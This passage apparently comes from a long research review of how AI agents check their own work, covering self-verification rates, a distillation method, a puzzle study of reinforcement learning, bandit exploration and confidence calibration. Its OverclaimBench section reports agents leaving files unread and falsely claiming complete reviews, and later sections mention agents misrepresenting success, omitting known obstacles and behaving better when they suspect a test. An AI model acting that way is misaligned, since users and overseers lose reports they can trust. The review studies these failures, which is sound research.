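| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0% | 26.6% | 69.8% | 23.7% | 29.8% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 19.9% | 38.2% | 71.5% | 25.4% | 43.9% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32.0% | 56.9% | 63.4% | 55.0% | 54.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 40.6% | 77.2% | 48.9% | 67.9% | 55.8% |
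| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.2% | 77.5% | 57.8% | 71.2% | 67.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49.2% | 78.7% | 49.6% | 75.5% | 64.2% |

Stronger agents detected a smaller share of their errors. Across all ten agents, the correlation between detection rate and final accuracy is −0.92. This is probably because stronger agents avoid the obvious errors and the remaining ones are harder to detect, not because they are worse at checking.

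Luo and colleagues emphasize another correlation, of 0.98, between the share of detected errors that an agent repaired and its final accuracy, which they take as a sign of how important repair is. But the correlation is partly built in, because every repaired solution is also a final success. The two measures count the same outcomes in the roughly 42% of cases where the first solution was wrong and the error was detected. General skill also raises both measures. The accuracy of the first solutions, before any repair, also has a 0.98 correlation with final accuracy, so the correlation for repair doesn't show that repair in particular is the thing to improve.

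In Tyen and colleagues' puzzles, finding errors was harder than fixing them. The weakest terminal agents have more trouble with fixing, since they detect about 70% of their errors but repair only about a quarter of those.

### Why nearly every agent ran a check

The study counts even minimal actions as checks, such as printing a file the agent has just written or confirming that the file exists. The rate of 99.53% therefore shows that agents look at their finished work, but not that they test everything the task requires.

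All ten agents ran in a scaffold called Terminus-2, which gives the model one terminal and requires it to write an analysis and a plan before each set of commands. Its basic prompt contains no instruction to check work, which Luo and colleagues see as evidence that the habit of checking comes from the models. But having to write an analysis at every turn may encourage an agent to look at its results. The instructions for classifying trajectories also mention confirmation prompts, which suggests that the scaffold has agents confirm that they are finished, and this could easily lead to another check.

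All ten models had finished their training, so the study can't show what reinforcement learning contributed. But it is evidence against the claim that trained agents don't check their work. These agents lacked a way to choose checks that would expose their own mistakes.

### Learning to check from a stronger model

In ordinary distillation, a stronger "teacher" model performs the whole task, and a smaller "student" model learns to imitate it. The student therefore learns to check and repair the teacher's solutions, but in use it has to check its own, which may contain quite different errors.

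Luo and colleagues' remedy, Student-Conditioned Verification Distillation (SCVD), changes who writes the first solution. The student works until it has a complete solution, right or wrong. The teacher then takes over in the same environment, with the same history, and checks the solution, repairs any errors and checks again. If the final result passes the official tests, the trajectory becomes a training example. The student learns only from the teacher's part, by minimizing

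L = −Σ log π(aₜ | x, τ₍<ₜ₎), summed over t ≥ t_c

Here x is the task, τ₍<ₜ₎ is the trajectory before step t, aₜ is the teacher's action, and t_c is the point where the teacher takes over. The term π is the probability the student gives that action. The student's earlier actions remain in the context, but training doesn't reinforce them.

The teacher follows a long instruction while it collects the examples. It must identify what the task requires and accept only command output or the state of the environment as evidence. It must not derive the expected answer from the code it is testing. When a check fails, it must first work out whether the solution or the check is wrong. The researchers delete this instruction before training so the student learns to behave this way unprompted.

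They trained three models with GLM-5.2 as the teacher, using about 7,500 tasks for each model and the same tasks for both methods. The table shows the share of tasks completed. They used SWE-bench Verified to test whether the training harmed other skills.

| Student and benchmark | Before training | Ordinary distillation | SCVD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, TerminalBench2.1 | 26.6% | 27.7% | 36.3% |
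| Qwen3.5-27B, TerminalBench2.1 | 46.4% | 55.1% | 63.3% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, TerminalBench2.1 | 38.2% | 45.3% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, SWE-bench Verified | 62.0% | 36.1% | 59.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, SWE-bench Verified | 70.5% | 64.1% | 72.7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, SWE-bench Verified | 65.7% | 53.5% | 70.0% |

SCVD beat ordinary distillation on TerminalBench2.1 by an average of 7.1 points. About 4.1 of these points came from better first solutions and only 3.0 from what the students did afterwards, even though SCVD trained them only on the phase after the first solution. Luo and colleagues suggest that learning to check also improves earlier decisions. For example, an agent that expects to test a script on an address with a port number may write the script differently.

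The teacher's special instruction could also explain some of the lead, since the paper describes it only for SCVD. A further test on Qwen3.5-9B is better controlled, because the teacher always wrote the continuation and only the author of the first solution changed. The trained student completed 33.3% of tasks when it had written the first solutions itself and 29.2% when the teacher had. Solutions by two other Qwen models gave results in between, though these results varied by 4 to 5 points from run to run.

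On tasks that all versions could solve, students trained with SCVD wrote about three to four times as much text as before but took 12% to 36% fewer turns. Their total token use stayed the same or fell, because with fewer turns they reread the history less often.

In Kumar and colleagues' work on SCoRe, imitation failed because of a mismatch between the errors in the training examples and the errors the model made. SCVD reduces this mismatch because its examples contain the student's own errors, but some mismatch remains because the student made those errors before training. SCVD uses no reinforcement learning, so its success shows that agents can learn better checking by imitation. It doesn't show whether earlier reinforcement learning had made their checking worse.

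### Reviews with unread files

In a terminal task, the agent checks something it has made, whereas a code review or an audit consists entirely of checking, and the user receives only a report. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents read everything they were asked to review and whether they admitted it when they didn't. Their benchmark, OverclaimBench, has five scenarios with planted defects.

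| Task | Files | Defects | Example of a defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit the security of a billing service | 100 | 4 | The service stores and returns full card numbers |
| Review the configuration of a computer system | 100 | 1 | A fraud alarm triggers no response |
| Decide whether a payments service is ready for release | 221 | 4 | A batch request checks permission only for the first account |
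| Check a collection of mathematical proofs | 240 | 3 | A step in a proof is wrong |
| Plan a software team's next round of work | 519 | 3 | A backup job reports success while failing |

Eight models ran in their makers' own command-line programs, and four models with downloadable weights ran in Claude Code. Each model attempted every scenario 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews, which left 1,140 runs. The largest scenario would fill 76% of the smallest context window among the eight proprietary models, so those models had room for every file. The prompts also asked agents to report how they had scoped their review.

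A file counted as read if the output of any command contained at least one line that appeared in no other file. This standard is lenient, since a text search that returned one such line was enough. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, then compared the agent's final reply and saved report with the list of files the agent had read.

Agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of runs. In 52.8% of these incomplete reviews, the agent falsely claimed to have read everything, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the unread files. Smyth and colleagues call both kinds of report misleading and put their combined share of incomplete reviews at 80.4%. The table shows how 100 runs ended for seven of the models.

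| Model | Read every file | Admitted a gap | Didn't mention the gap | Falsely claimed a full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22 | 3 | 31 | 44 |
| Grok 4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 |
| GLM-5.3 | 40 | 21 | 8 | 31 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 33 | 10 | 15 | 42 |

Grok seldom made a false claim, but it usually left the gap out of its report. Among incomplete reviews, the share that were misleading ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

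A run with one unread file out of 519 counts as incomplete, so the 67.9% figure is a poor measure of how much the agents skipped. An agent that reads each file with 99.8% probability would finish all 519 only about 35% of the time. But agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it, so small oversights don't explain the false claims.

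### What the agents missed

Agents reported 83.2% of the defects whose evidence they had read in full, but only 1.8% of the others. The next table shows how incomplete reading affected each kind of review.

| Review | Defects missed |
|---|---|
| Read every file | 32.4% |
| Falsely claimed a full review | 58.2% |
| Didn't mention the gap | 42.0% |
| Admitted the gap | 76.8% |

Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had read every file. The false claim didn't cause the misses. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed even more, though many of these admissions came from the proof review, where defects were especially hard to find. But a user who gets an honest report knows that someone still has to look at the remaining files.

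Agents also overlooked some defects that they had read. When Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single proof with a faulty step, it sometimes restated the step in its correct form, without mentioning the change, and approved the proof. The same reports included the claim that every step had a justification, when the faulty step was the only one without any. The researchers suspect that the model recognized a familiar argument and reconstructed it from memory. If so, this is a confirmation-style error, in which the model read what it expected to see.

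To test whether help with the reading would solve the problem, the researchers reran six of the models, either requiring or forbidding subagents, which are separate agents that the main agent starts and supervises. Subagents raised the average share of files read from 86.9% to 97.3% and the share of defects reported from 49.9% to 69.6%. But among incomplete reviews, the share with misleading reports rose from 80.7% to 93.8%.

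Smyth and colleagues conclude that subagents don't improve honesty. But the overall number of misleading reports matters more to a user, and it fell by a third, from 276 to 183 of 600 reviews. The rise among incomplete reviews may not reflect dishonesty, since the remaining gaps were probably smaller and easier to overlook, and the main agent may have lacked information about which files its subagents had skipped. For Claude Opus 5, only six reviews remained incomplete, too few to support a conclusion.

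### Partial checks in both settings

Across the two studies, DeepSeek V4 Flash checked its first solution in 100% of the terminal trajectories but read every file in only 33% of the reviews. The difference must come from the tasks, the scaffolds or the way the researchers counted, and not from the model's training alone, since the training was complete in both cases.

Much of the difference between the two settings comes from how checks were counted. An agent on the command line needed one relevant check of one property, while a reviewer had to read part of each of up to 519 files. If Luo and colleagues had required a check of every requirement, their rate would surely have been lower than 99.53%. Checks that covered too little probably also explain many of the wrong solutions that passed. In both settings, agents seem to start checking readily and then treat a partial check as a complete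 one.

Terminal tasks also make mistakes easier to notice than file reviews do. A broken script usually produces an error message when run, but nothing alerts an agent to a file it hasn't read, so the agent has to keep track itself. Reading on also takes more work than running another test, and it seldom turns up anything new.

Smyth and colleagues designed their scenarios to make thorough reading difficult, partly because simpler collections of files didn't reliably produce the behavior. They developed the scenarios mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have put Anthropic's models at a disadvantage. Their rates apply to long, tedious reviews and don't show how often agents mislead users in general. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents severely misrepresented their success in around 2%, for example by claiming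 that a review agent had approved their work. Failing to mention an unread file is much less severe, so the 2% figure is compatible with Smyth and colleagues' rates.

### Whether training rewards the appearance of success

Smyth and colleagues suggest two ways training could produce false claims. A grader that sees only the final report may reward a convincing claim of completeness as much as a complete review, or more than an honest admission that the review is incomplete. Alternatively, the training tasks may have been so easy that agents always did the work they reported. The reward would then never have distinguished doing the work from claiming to have done it, and the difference would appear only on longer tasks.

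The first explanation doesn't apply to hidden tests, which examine only the finished code. But a review is mostly text, which can mislead the person or model grading it. OpenAI blamed this kind of grading for false claims that its earlier model o3 made about its own actions, and responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding admissions of failure. The three GPT-5.6 models came later but still gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. Either the effect of this training didn't extend to tasks that are possible but tedious, or other parts of the training outweighed it.

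Smyth and colleagues didn't test either explanation or compare any model before and after reinforcement learning. They used the agent's record to define a false claim, without assuming anything about its intent. An agent that loses track of its reading and believes it has finished is overconfident, but it might write the same report as an agent that knowingly hides what it hasn't read, which isn't overconfidence.

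The second kind of fault seems to have become more common in one recent family of models. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that the new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the accompanying system card describes these obstacles as known to the models. The models therefore left known evidence out of their reports, whereas Zeng and colleagues' agents often reported their failing tests and stopped anyway.

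OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. The models could therefore report obstacles when instructed to, much as BLACKSWAN's agents could find errors that they didn't normally look for. Mowshowitz is less reassured by the unchanged scores on the other tests. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing that it was being tested, and if a model behaves better when it suspects a test, it would score well without having improved. OpenAI compared successive releases, so its results can't show whether reinforcement learning or some other change made the omissions more frequent.

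## A puzzle experiment that compares models before and after reinforcement learning

Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues tested the same models immediately before and after reinforcement learning, on a puzzle simple enough that they could calculate the right decision at every step. Their experiment is the cleanest test so far of whether outcome reward makes agents less likely to revise their earlier conclusions.

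### The locked chest

A locked chest blocks a room's exit, and a key and a hammer lie beside it. The agent can pick up a tool, use it on the chest, and leave once the chest is out of the way. It earns a reward of 1 if it leaves within a step limit and 0 otherwise.

In the normal world, the key works 80% of the time and the hammer never works. In a changed world, the key never works and the hammer always works. Every failed attempt returns "nothing", so when the key fails, the agent can't tell from the response whether it was unlucky or the world has changed. A coding agent is in a similar position when a familiar library call fails, because it may have made a typo or the library may have changed.

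Suppose a share v of chests have changed. The key fails k times in a row with probability 0.2ᵏ if the chest is normal, and with certainty if it has changed. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the chest has changed after k failures is

π(k) = v / (v + (1 − v) × 0.2ᵏ)

If v is 0.05, one failure raises this probability from 5% to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2), or 21%. A second failure raises it to 57%, and a third to 87%.

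If the agent has time for only one more attempt, the hammer works with probability π and the key with probability 0.8(1 − π). The hammer is better when π is above 0.8 / 1.8, or about 0.44. After the key fails once, it is still the better choice, with a 63% chance of working against the hammer's 21%. After it fails twice, the hammer is better, with a 57% chance against the key's 35%. An ideal agent therefore tries the key twice and then switches to the hammer.

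To measure what a model would do, the researchers took the probabilities it gave to the two actions and calculated

s(k) = p(hammer) / (p(hammer) + p(key))

If a model hedges in line with the evidence, s(k) equals π(k), so it picks the hammer 57% of the time after two failures. If a model always makes the better choice, s(k) is 0 below the threshold and 1 above it.

### Why the models learned only from these games

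Nobody knows how strongly pre-training taught an ordinary language model that keys open chests, or what probability the model assigns to them jamming, so it is impossible to say how many failures should change its prediction. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues avoided this problem by writing all the training data themselves. They trained each model from scratch on 9 million games in a language of 108 words and symbols. The standard version of the model had 10.7 million parameters.

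A scripted Bayesian player produced the games. It always tried the usual tool first and, after k failures, switched to the alternative with probability π(k). The games covered 39 rules, each pairing an obstacle with its usual tool, and the researchers tested the models on nine of them. Each alternative tool was the usual tool for another obstacle, so the hammer, for example, was familiar and only its use on the chest was unusual.

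The models copied the player closely. For a rule that changed 5% of the time, they gave the hammer a probability of 22% after one failure and 56% after two, close to the exact values of 21% and 57%. Wang and colleagues' household agents showed belief inertia when an observation contradicted their beliefs, but these models revised their bets by almost exactly the right amount. If they revised too little after reinforcement learning, the training would be the cause.

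### More decisive in both directions

The researchers then trained the models with a version of GRPO. One might expect this to make them more stubborn, because the key usually works, so the agent used it in most rewarded games. The table shows the average results.

| Share of chests that change | Failures so far | Chance that this chest has changed | Hammer's share before training | Hammer's share after training | Better tool |
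|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 21% | 22% | 10% | Key |
| 5% | 2 | 57% | 56% | 77% | Hammer |
| 30% | 1 | 68% | 67% | 84% | Hammer |

In each case, training moved the model toward the better tool. The model became slower to switch when switching was premature and quicker to switch when it was justified. This happened in all six combinations of reward and group size that the researchers tried. On new problems, training closed 74% to 95% of the gap in reward between the original model and the best possible player.

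The trained models' choices no longer match the evidence. After two failures, they choose the hammer 77% of the time, although the chance that the chest has changed is only 57%. Outcome reward explains this, because an agent that splits its choices earns less reward even when its uncertainty is accurate. With one attempt left, an agent that splits its choices 57 to 43 wins about 47% of the time. An agent that splits them 77 to 23 wins 52%, and one that always picks the hammer wins 57%.

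The experiment shows that after such training, the probabilities a model gives to its actions are a poor guide to the strength of the evidence. This is not quite the same as an agent overrating its chance of success, since an agent could choose the hammer every time and still report, correctly, that it has a 57% chance of working. These models have no way to report anything, so the experiment can't show whether they no longer encode the odds or only stopped choosing actions in proportion to them.

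The training also used the same rates of change as the test. If 30% of chests began to change instead of 5%, an agent should switch after a single failure. But training on the reliable rule cut the chance of switching after one failure from 22% to 10%, so an agent that kept this habit would be slower to switch than the original model. The researchers didn't test such a shift, though real agents often face one when software changes after their training.

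### When the right action is rare

All the models so far had often seen the player switch at the right time. To make switching rarer, the researchers mixed in games by a second player, who kept trying the key until it had failed four times. That was too late to matter in the reinforcement learning. By varying the mixture, they made the hammer appear after two failures in as many as 1 in 23 decisions or as few as 1 in 23,000. Only 5% of chests changed, so the hammer was still the better choice after two failures.

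The experiment covered seven levels of rarity for the hammer, with ten models at each level and groups of 4, 16 or 64 attempts, for 210 training runs in all. At the level where the hammer appeared most often, 21 of 30 runs learned to switch. At the three rarest levels, where it appeared in at most 1 in 232 decisions, none of the 90 runs did.

In those runs, training cut the model's already small probability of trying the hammer by between a quarter and a half. The model became more stubborn even though the reward favoured switching after two failures. Training pushes the model toward the hammer in proportion to how often the model tries it, so when attempts are very rare, the much more frequent lesson that keys open chests probably outweighs that push.

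The runs also tended to succeed or fail completely. Of the 210 runs, 138 learned to switch on none of the nine rules, 53 on all nine, and 19 on some. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on one of the rules during training, yet its probability of switching on that rule rose by 93 percentage points. It had apparently learned a general habit of trying the other tool after repeated failure. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues suggest that the rules share one internal mechanism, so success on any rule strengthens the habit for all of them, but they haven't looked inside the models to check.

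Chance also strongly affected the results. The same starting model could learn to switch with one group size and fail with another. A developer who trains a model once and sees no improvement might wrongly conclude that reinforcement learning can't teach the behavior.

### Counting the groups that contain a success

Because GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails, a group on a changed chest can teach the model to switch only if at least one attempt switches and wins. If a single attempt does so with probability p, the chance that a group of N attempts contains such a success is

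1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

Adding this up over all the groups in a run gives D, the expected number of successful groups, which the researchers could calculate before the training began. They fitted a curve to 400 runs that relates it to the chance that a run learns to switch on most of the rules:

P = 1 − exp(−exp(−5.75 + 3.47 log₁₀ D))

The chance is about 10% with 10 expected successful groups, even with about 35, and 90% with about 80.

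Suppose p is 0.001 and N is 16. The chance that a group contains a success is then 1 − 0.999¹⁶, or about 1.6%. If this held for every problem, a run would need about 2,200 groups to average 35 successful ones. But in the puzzle the hammer can win only on the 5% of chests that have changed, so the run would need about 44,000 groups. The standard run had 102,400 attempts, or 6,400 groups of 16. That would produce only about five successful groups on average, which gives the run roughly a 4% chance of learning to switch. The same arithmetic applies to an agent that rarely checks its work carefully.

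Group size matters too. The next table gives the expected number of successful groups for the standard budget, assuming that p is the same on every changed chest.

| Attempts per group | Groups with a changed chest | Successful groups if p = 0.001 | Successful groups if p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,280 | 5.1 | 50 |
| 16 | 320 | 5.1 | 48 |
| 64 | 80 | 5.0 | 38 |
| 256 | 20 | 4.5 | 18 |

When success is very rare, group size makes little difference, because few groups of any size contain more than one success. When success is more common, large groups contain several successes each, so fewer groups contain any. All runs in the experiment used the same number of attempts. With the most frequent switching, 9 of 10 runs succeeded with groups of 4 or 16, 3 of 10 with groups of 64, and 1 of 10 with groups of 256.

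Under the formula for the version of GRPO that Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues use, a second success among 256 attempts nearly doubles the group's push toward the hammer. This does not support their explanation that a second success adds little because the group is already pushing that way. Larger groups may do worse for another reason, such as concentrating the successes in fewer training steps. There is still strong evidence that the number of successful groups predicts the outcome. The researchers changed the training recipe in twelve ways, including the optimizer, the learning rate and the size of the model, and in every case this number was a better predictor than the number of successful attempts or of distinct problems solved. The changes did affect how many successful groups a run needed. A lower learning rate, for instance, required two to three times as many.

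The count also helps explain the 90 failed runs, which were too short for reinforcement learning to teach the rare action. The researchers trained 20 more runs at the highest of the three switch frequencies in that group, with four or eight times the standard training budget. The formula predicted that 15.1 of them would learn to switch, and 15 did. For a switch ten times rarer, the formula implies that a run would need about 40 times the standard budget to have an even chance of learning it.

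A developer with a fixed set of problems can also repeat them. With the number of groups held constant, 6 of 10 runs succeeded when the model saw each problem once, and all 10 succeeded when it saw each problem 32 times, perhaps because each success made the next one on that problem more likely. A single long run succeeded in 9 of 10 cases, but when the researchers divided the same budget among eight fresh starts, at least one start succeeded in only 3 of 10.

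### From the puzzle to real agents

These models have between 1.3 million and 85 million parameters. They write no reasoning and face only one kind of decision, whether to switch tools after a failure. The failure is always in plain view, so the experiment can't show whether training makes agents less likely to look for evidence or to read it carefully. The figure of 35 groups is specific to this puzzle and training recipe, and the researchers tested only variants of GRPO.

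The researchers also tested OLMo-3-7B on the puzzle. It is an ordinary language model whose developers have published versions from several stages of its training. After one failure, the final version switched tools 95% of the time when pre-training had given it a weak association between the obstacle and the usual tool, and 74% of the time when the association was strong. It switched more readily than the version that predates the later stages of training, but those stages include more than reinforcement learning, so the comparison doesn't isolate its effect. The researchers couldn't train the model on the game because it made too many invalid moves.

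*OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) compares a real coding agent before and after reinforcement learning, on the same 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified with three attempts at each. After training, the agent reasoned more, used more tools and corrected itself more often. It solved 18 tasks that it had failed before training, and failed one that it had solved. Its tool errors rose from 5.9 to 8.8 per attempt, so part of the extra self-correction may only reflect extra mistakes. Still, these results are direct evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning generally makes agents explore less or stop correcting themselves.

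Some evidence from mathematics also suggests that reinforcement learning builds on what a model already does. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 school problems that a small model got wrong before this training and right afterwards. Given 64 tries at each problem, the original model solved all 29. On average, 23.5% of its tries were correct, so a group of tries of ordinary size would usually have included a correct one.

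### Greedy agents

The decision about the key and the hammer is one of many in which an agent must choose between an option that has worked and others it knows less about. The standard example is the multi-armed bandit, a row of buttons or slot machines with different average payouts. The agent's goal is to find the best one without wasting too many presses on the others.

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, gave this problem to Google's Gemma 2 models, which could see all their earlier presses and payouts. With ten buttons and 50 presses, the 2-billion-parameter model tried 40% of the buttons on average, and the 9-billion and 27-billion models tried 65%. With 20 buttons, the largest models tried only 45%. The models mostly stopped trying new buttons after about ten presses and kept pressing the best one they had found, which the paper calls greediness.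 This is a confirmation-style error, because an agent that never presses a button can't learn that it pays more.

The smallest model also tended to press whichever button appeared most often in its history, even if the payout was low. It chose the most frequent button 96% of the time in this test, compared with 14% for the largest model.

The researchers then trained the smaller models with reinforcement learning, using the payout of each press as the reward. The share of buttons that the smallest model tried fell at first but had risen by 12 percentage points by the end of training. When the model's history contained ten or fewer repetitions, the share of choices that copied the most frequent button fell from 70% to 35%. In a separate experiment on tic-tac-toe, the model's average score against a random opponent rose from 0.15 to 0.75, where a win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1.

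Training therefore reduced greediness but left much of it in place. Adding a bonus of 1 for each button the agent hadn't yet tried raised the share of buttons tried from about 50% to 70%. Making the agent try every button at the start also greatly improved its results. When the buttons had numbers instead of colours, the largest model tried almost 90% of them without any training, so the wording of the task had a larger effect on that model than reinforcement learning had on the small one.

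The results for the 9-billion-parameter model are less clear. According to the paper's main text, training improved the model's payouts, but the appendix describes a setting where the untrained version did better, possibly because exploring loses more than it gains in such a short game.

In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) found the opposite effect on exploration. They trained Qwen2.5 models on similar problems using three kinds of reward: the payout itself, a reward based on how good the chosen button really was, and a reward of 1 whenever the agent made the same choice as UCB, a standard algorithm for this problem. The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter model with five buttons. A choice is greedy if the chosen button has the best average payout so far, and an agent has abandoned the best button if it never presses it between press 50 and press 300.

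| Agent | Greedy choices in the first 50 presses | Presses of the best button, out of 300 | Games in which the agent abandoned the best button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.7% | 63.1% | 0% |
| Trained on payouts | 78.3% | 79.8% | 1.6% |
| Trained on button quality | 83.7% | 81.1% | 3.1% |
| Trained to match UCB | 85.4% | 85.7% | 7.8% |
| UCB itself | 83.3% | 80.6% | 3.1% |

Training made these agents greedier but also better. UCB is greedy in 83% of its early choices, so the untrained model was not greedy enough. Gemma's problem was that it left many buttons untried. Training moved the model toward a better strategy in both papers, although they measure different things. Similarly, it moved the puzzle models toward the key in some cases and the hammer in others.

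The last column is more worrying. The percentages come from only 64 games, so 7.8% means five games, but the agent's reasoning shows how it came to give up on good buttons. UCB chooses the button with the highest score:

score = average payout + C √(ln t / n)

Here t is the number of presses so far, n is the number of times the agent has pressed that button, and C is a constant. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. It grows slowly while a button goes unpressed, so UCB eventually tries every button again. Early in training, the agent wrote this formula correctly but made arithmetic mistakes. By the end, it usually wrote ln(n + 1) in place of ln t. With C at 0.5, a button that the agent has pressed twice gets a bonus of 0.54 at press 10 and 0.84 at press 300 under the true formula. Under the agent's version, the bonus stays at 0.37 however long the game lasts, so the agent may never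 press a button again if its first two presses give low rewards.

In this case, reinforcement learning seems to have produced a confirmation-style error that the original model didn't make. The error arose because it reduced the model's reward very little. UCB itself settles on the greedy choice as a game goes on, so an agent that neglects the uncertainty term still matches UCB most of the time. A model trained to imitate written examples of UCB's calculations showed a similar effect, abandoning the best button in 6.2% of games.

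### Knowing and doing

An agent may also work out the right action and then take another. To measure how often this happens, Schmied and colleagues asked the largest Gemma model to write down the UCB formula, calculate every button's score and act on the result. They counted its reasoning as correct if the button with the highest calculated score was the right one. Its reasoning was correct in about 90% of steps according to the paper's detailed figures, or 87% according to its text. In the steps with correct reasoning, the model still pressed the best button it had already tried 64% of the time, and pressed the button with the highest calculated score only 24% of the time.

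In one example, the model had pressed blue four times, green seven times and the others never. It calculated scores of 1.17 for blue, 1.47 for green and infinity for the rest, and noted that it would explore the rest later. It then declared that green had the highest score and pressed it. The model went wrong in drawing a conclusion from the scores, not in acting on that conclusion.

The 64% figure also counts the same omission many times. An untried button always has an infinite score, so an agent that never presses one button makes a greedy choice on nearly every press.

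Schmied and colleagues report that reinforcement learning narrows this gap. But they measured the gap in the 27-billion-parameter model before any such training, because the smaller models struggled with the calculation. They ran their main training experiments on the smaller models. Their evidence shows that training improved exploration and payouts, but the claim that it brought actions closer to the model's own calculations is an inference.

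*Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested this more directly with three models that read images. In one task, the agent lifts cups one at a time to find a hidden object and may name a cup at any point. Before each action, it writes which answers are still possible, such as "cups 2, 4". As in the chest puzzle, the simulator can calculate exactly what the evidence implies.

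The untrained models often guessed too early. When the evidence was insufficient and they had just listed several possible answers, they gave a final answer anyway in 3% to 68% of turns, depending on the model and task. Training with an outcome reward lowered average accuracy with both GRPO and PPO.

The chest puzzle shows that an outcome reward can teach an agent when to answer if the right choice succeeds often enough. Sin and colleagues go too far in arguing that it can't because a lucky guess receives the same reward as a justified answer. An agent that guesses between two cups is right only half the time, while one that lifts a cup first can always answer correctly, so checking first brings more reward on average. But in a long game with many lucky guesses, the signal is noisy, and on one of the three benchmarks the untrained models reached sufficient evidence before answering in only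 0.4% of attempts. Training may have had too few examples of waiting for evidence to reinforce that behaviour.

The researchers' alternative scores each action against the exact evidence. With two cups left, naming either one brings a large penalty, even if the guess is right, and lifting another cup brings almost none. In turns where the agent had listed several possibilities, the share of premature answers fell to between 0.1% and 2.2%. Accuracy rose by 17.1% on average. The trained agents improved because they kept looking while their own lists still had more than one possible answer. Those lists were not consistently more accurate than before, and each step uncovered about as much as a step by the untrained models.

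## Rewarding accurate self-assessment during training

An outcome reward does not directly train a model to judge its own work accurately, so several research groups have added a second reward for accurate judgment. This second reward can make a model's stated confidence far more accurate, but it has done less to help agents find their mistakes.

### Confidence after training on correctness alone

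Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with GRPO, rewarding only correct answers. They measured the model's confidence both from the probabilities of the tokens it generated and by prompting it for a number. The token-based confidence rose during training from about 0.88 to above 0.98. The table shows averages over five test sets. Positive calibration error is a variant of ECE that counts only the bins in which confidence exceeds accuracy.

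| Measure | Token-based, before → after | Stated, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 49.0% → 60.4% | 46.4% → 57.4% |
| ECE | 0.311 → 0.248 | 0.435 → 0.372 |
| Positive calibration error | 0.312 → 0.362 | 0.426 → 0.363 |
| AUROC | 0.796 → 0.749 | 0.609 → 0.532 |

Ma and colleagues conclude that GRPO makes overconfidence worse, emphasizing the rise in positive calibration error from 0.312 to 0.362. But the other three calibration figures improved, and the 0.362 is hard to interpret. By the paper's formula, positive calibration error is one part of the ECE and can't exceed it, yet 0.362 is well above the ECE of 0.248. The researchers probably averaged over only the overconfident bins. If so, the gap between confidence and accuracy grew in those bins but shrank across all answers. The lower AUROCs are more worrying, because an external correction can repair calibration but not discrimination.

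The paper also offers a proof that GRPO causes overconfidence, based on the claim that a model earns the most reward by putting all its probability on a single correct solution. But a model that spreads its probability over many correct solutions earns just as much, so the reward doesn't require this concentration.

*Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) gives a better explanation. Suppose a model sees many questions that it can't tell apart, and "yes" is the right answer to 70% of them. Supervised training teaches it to give "yes" a probability of 70%, because it rewards matching the examples. An outcome reward instead pushes the probability toward 100%, because always saying "yes" earns the most reward. The same effect made the models in the chest puzzle more decisive than the evidence warranted.

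To test this, Xie and colleagues trained three copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the same data, one with supervised learning, one with GRPO and one with DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse responses. They measured the model's confidence by the relative probabilities it gave to the answer options. On open questions, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and used the relative probabilities of "yes" and "no". Over seven tasks, supervised training cut the ECE from 0.163 to 0.034, and GRPO cut it to 0.135. GRPO barely changed the AUROC, which was 0.806 before training and 0.809 after. These results don't support the paper's statement that GRPO degraded the reliability of the model's confidence. The starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, so the experiment shows that supervised training can repair calibration afterwards, but it doesn't show how the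 earlier training affected calibration.

Supervised training also made the model's confidence more useful for deciding when to look up information. The researchers had the model do so whenever its confidence fell below a threshold. The original model's confidence was nearly always close to 0 or 1, so raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 only increased the share of questions it looked up from 25% to 31%. After supervised training, the same change raised the share from 2% to 84%. Looking up 58% of the questions then gave 95% of the accuracy gain from looking up all of them.

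Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, also trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on mathematics, but got the opposite result from Ma and colleagues. The ECE of the model's stated confidence fell from 0.472 to 0.199, and its AUROC rose from 0.644 to 0.775. Accuracy also rose, from 43.9% to 70.6%. If nearly all the calibration error was overconfidence, the model's average confidence was about 91% both before and after training, and ECE fell because accuracy moved closer to that level.

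### A reward for honest confidence

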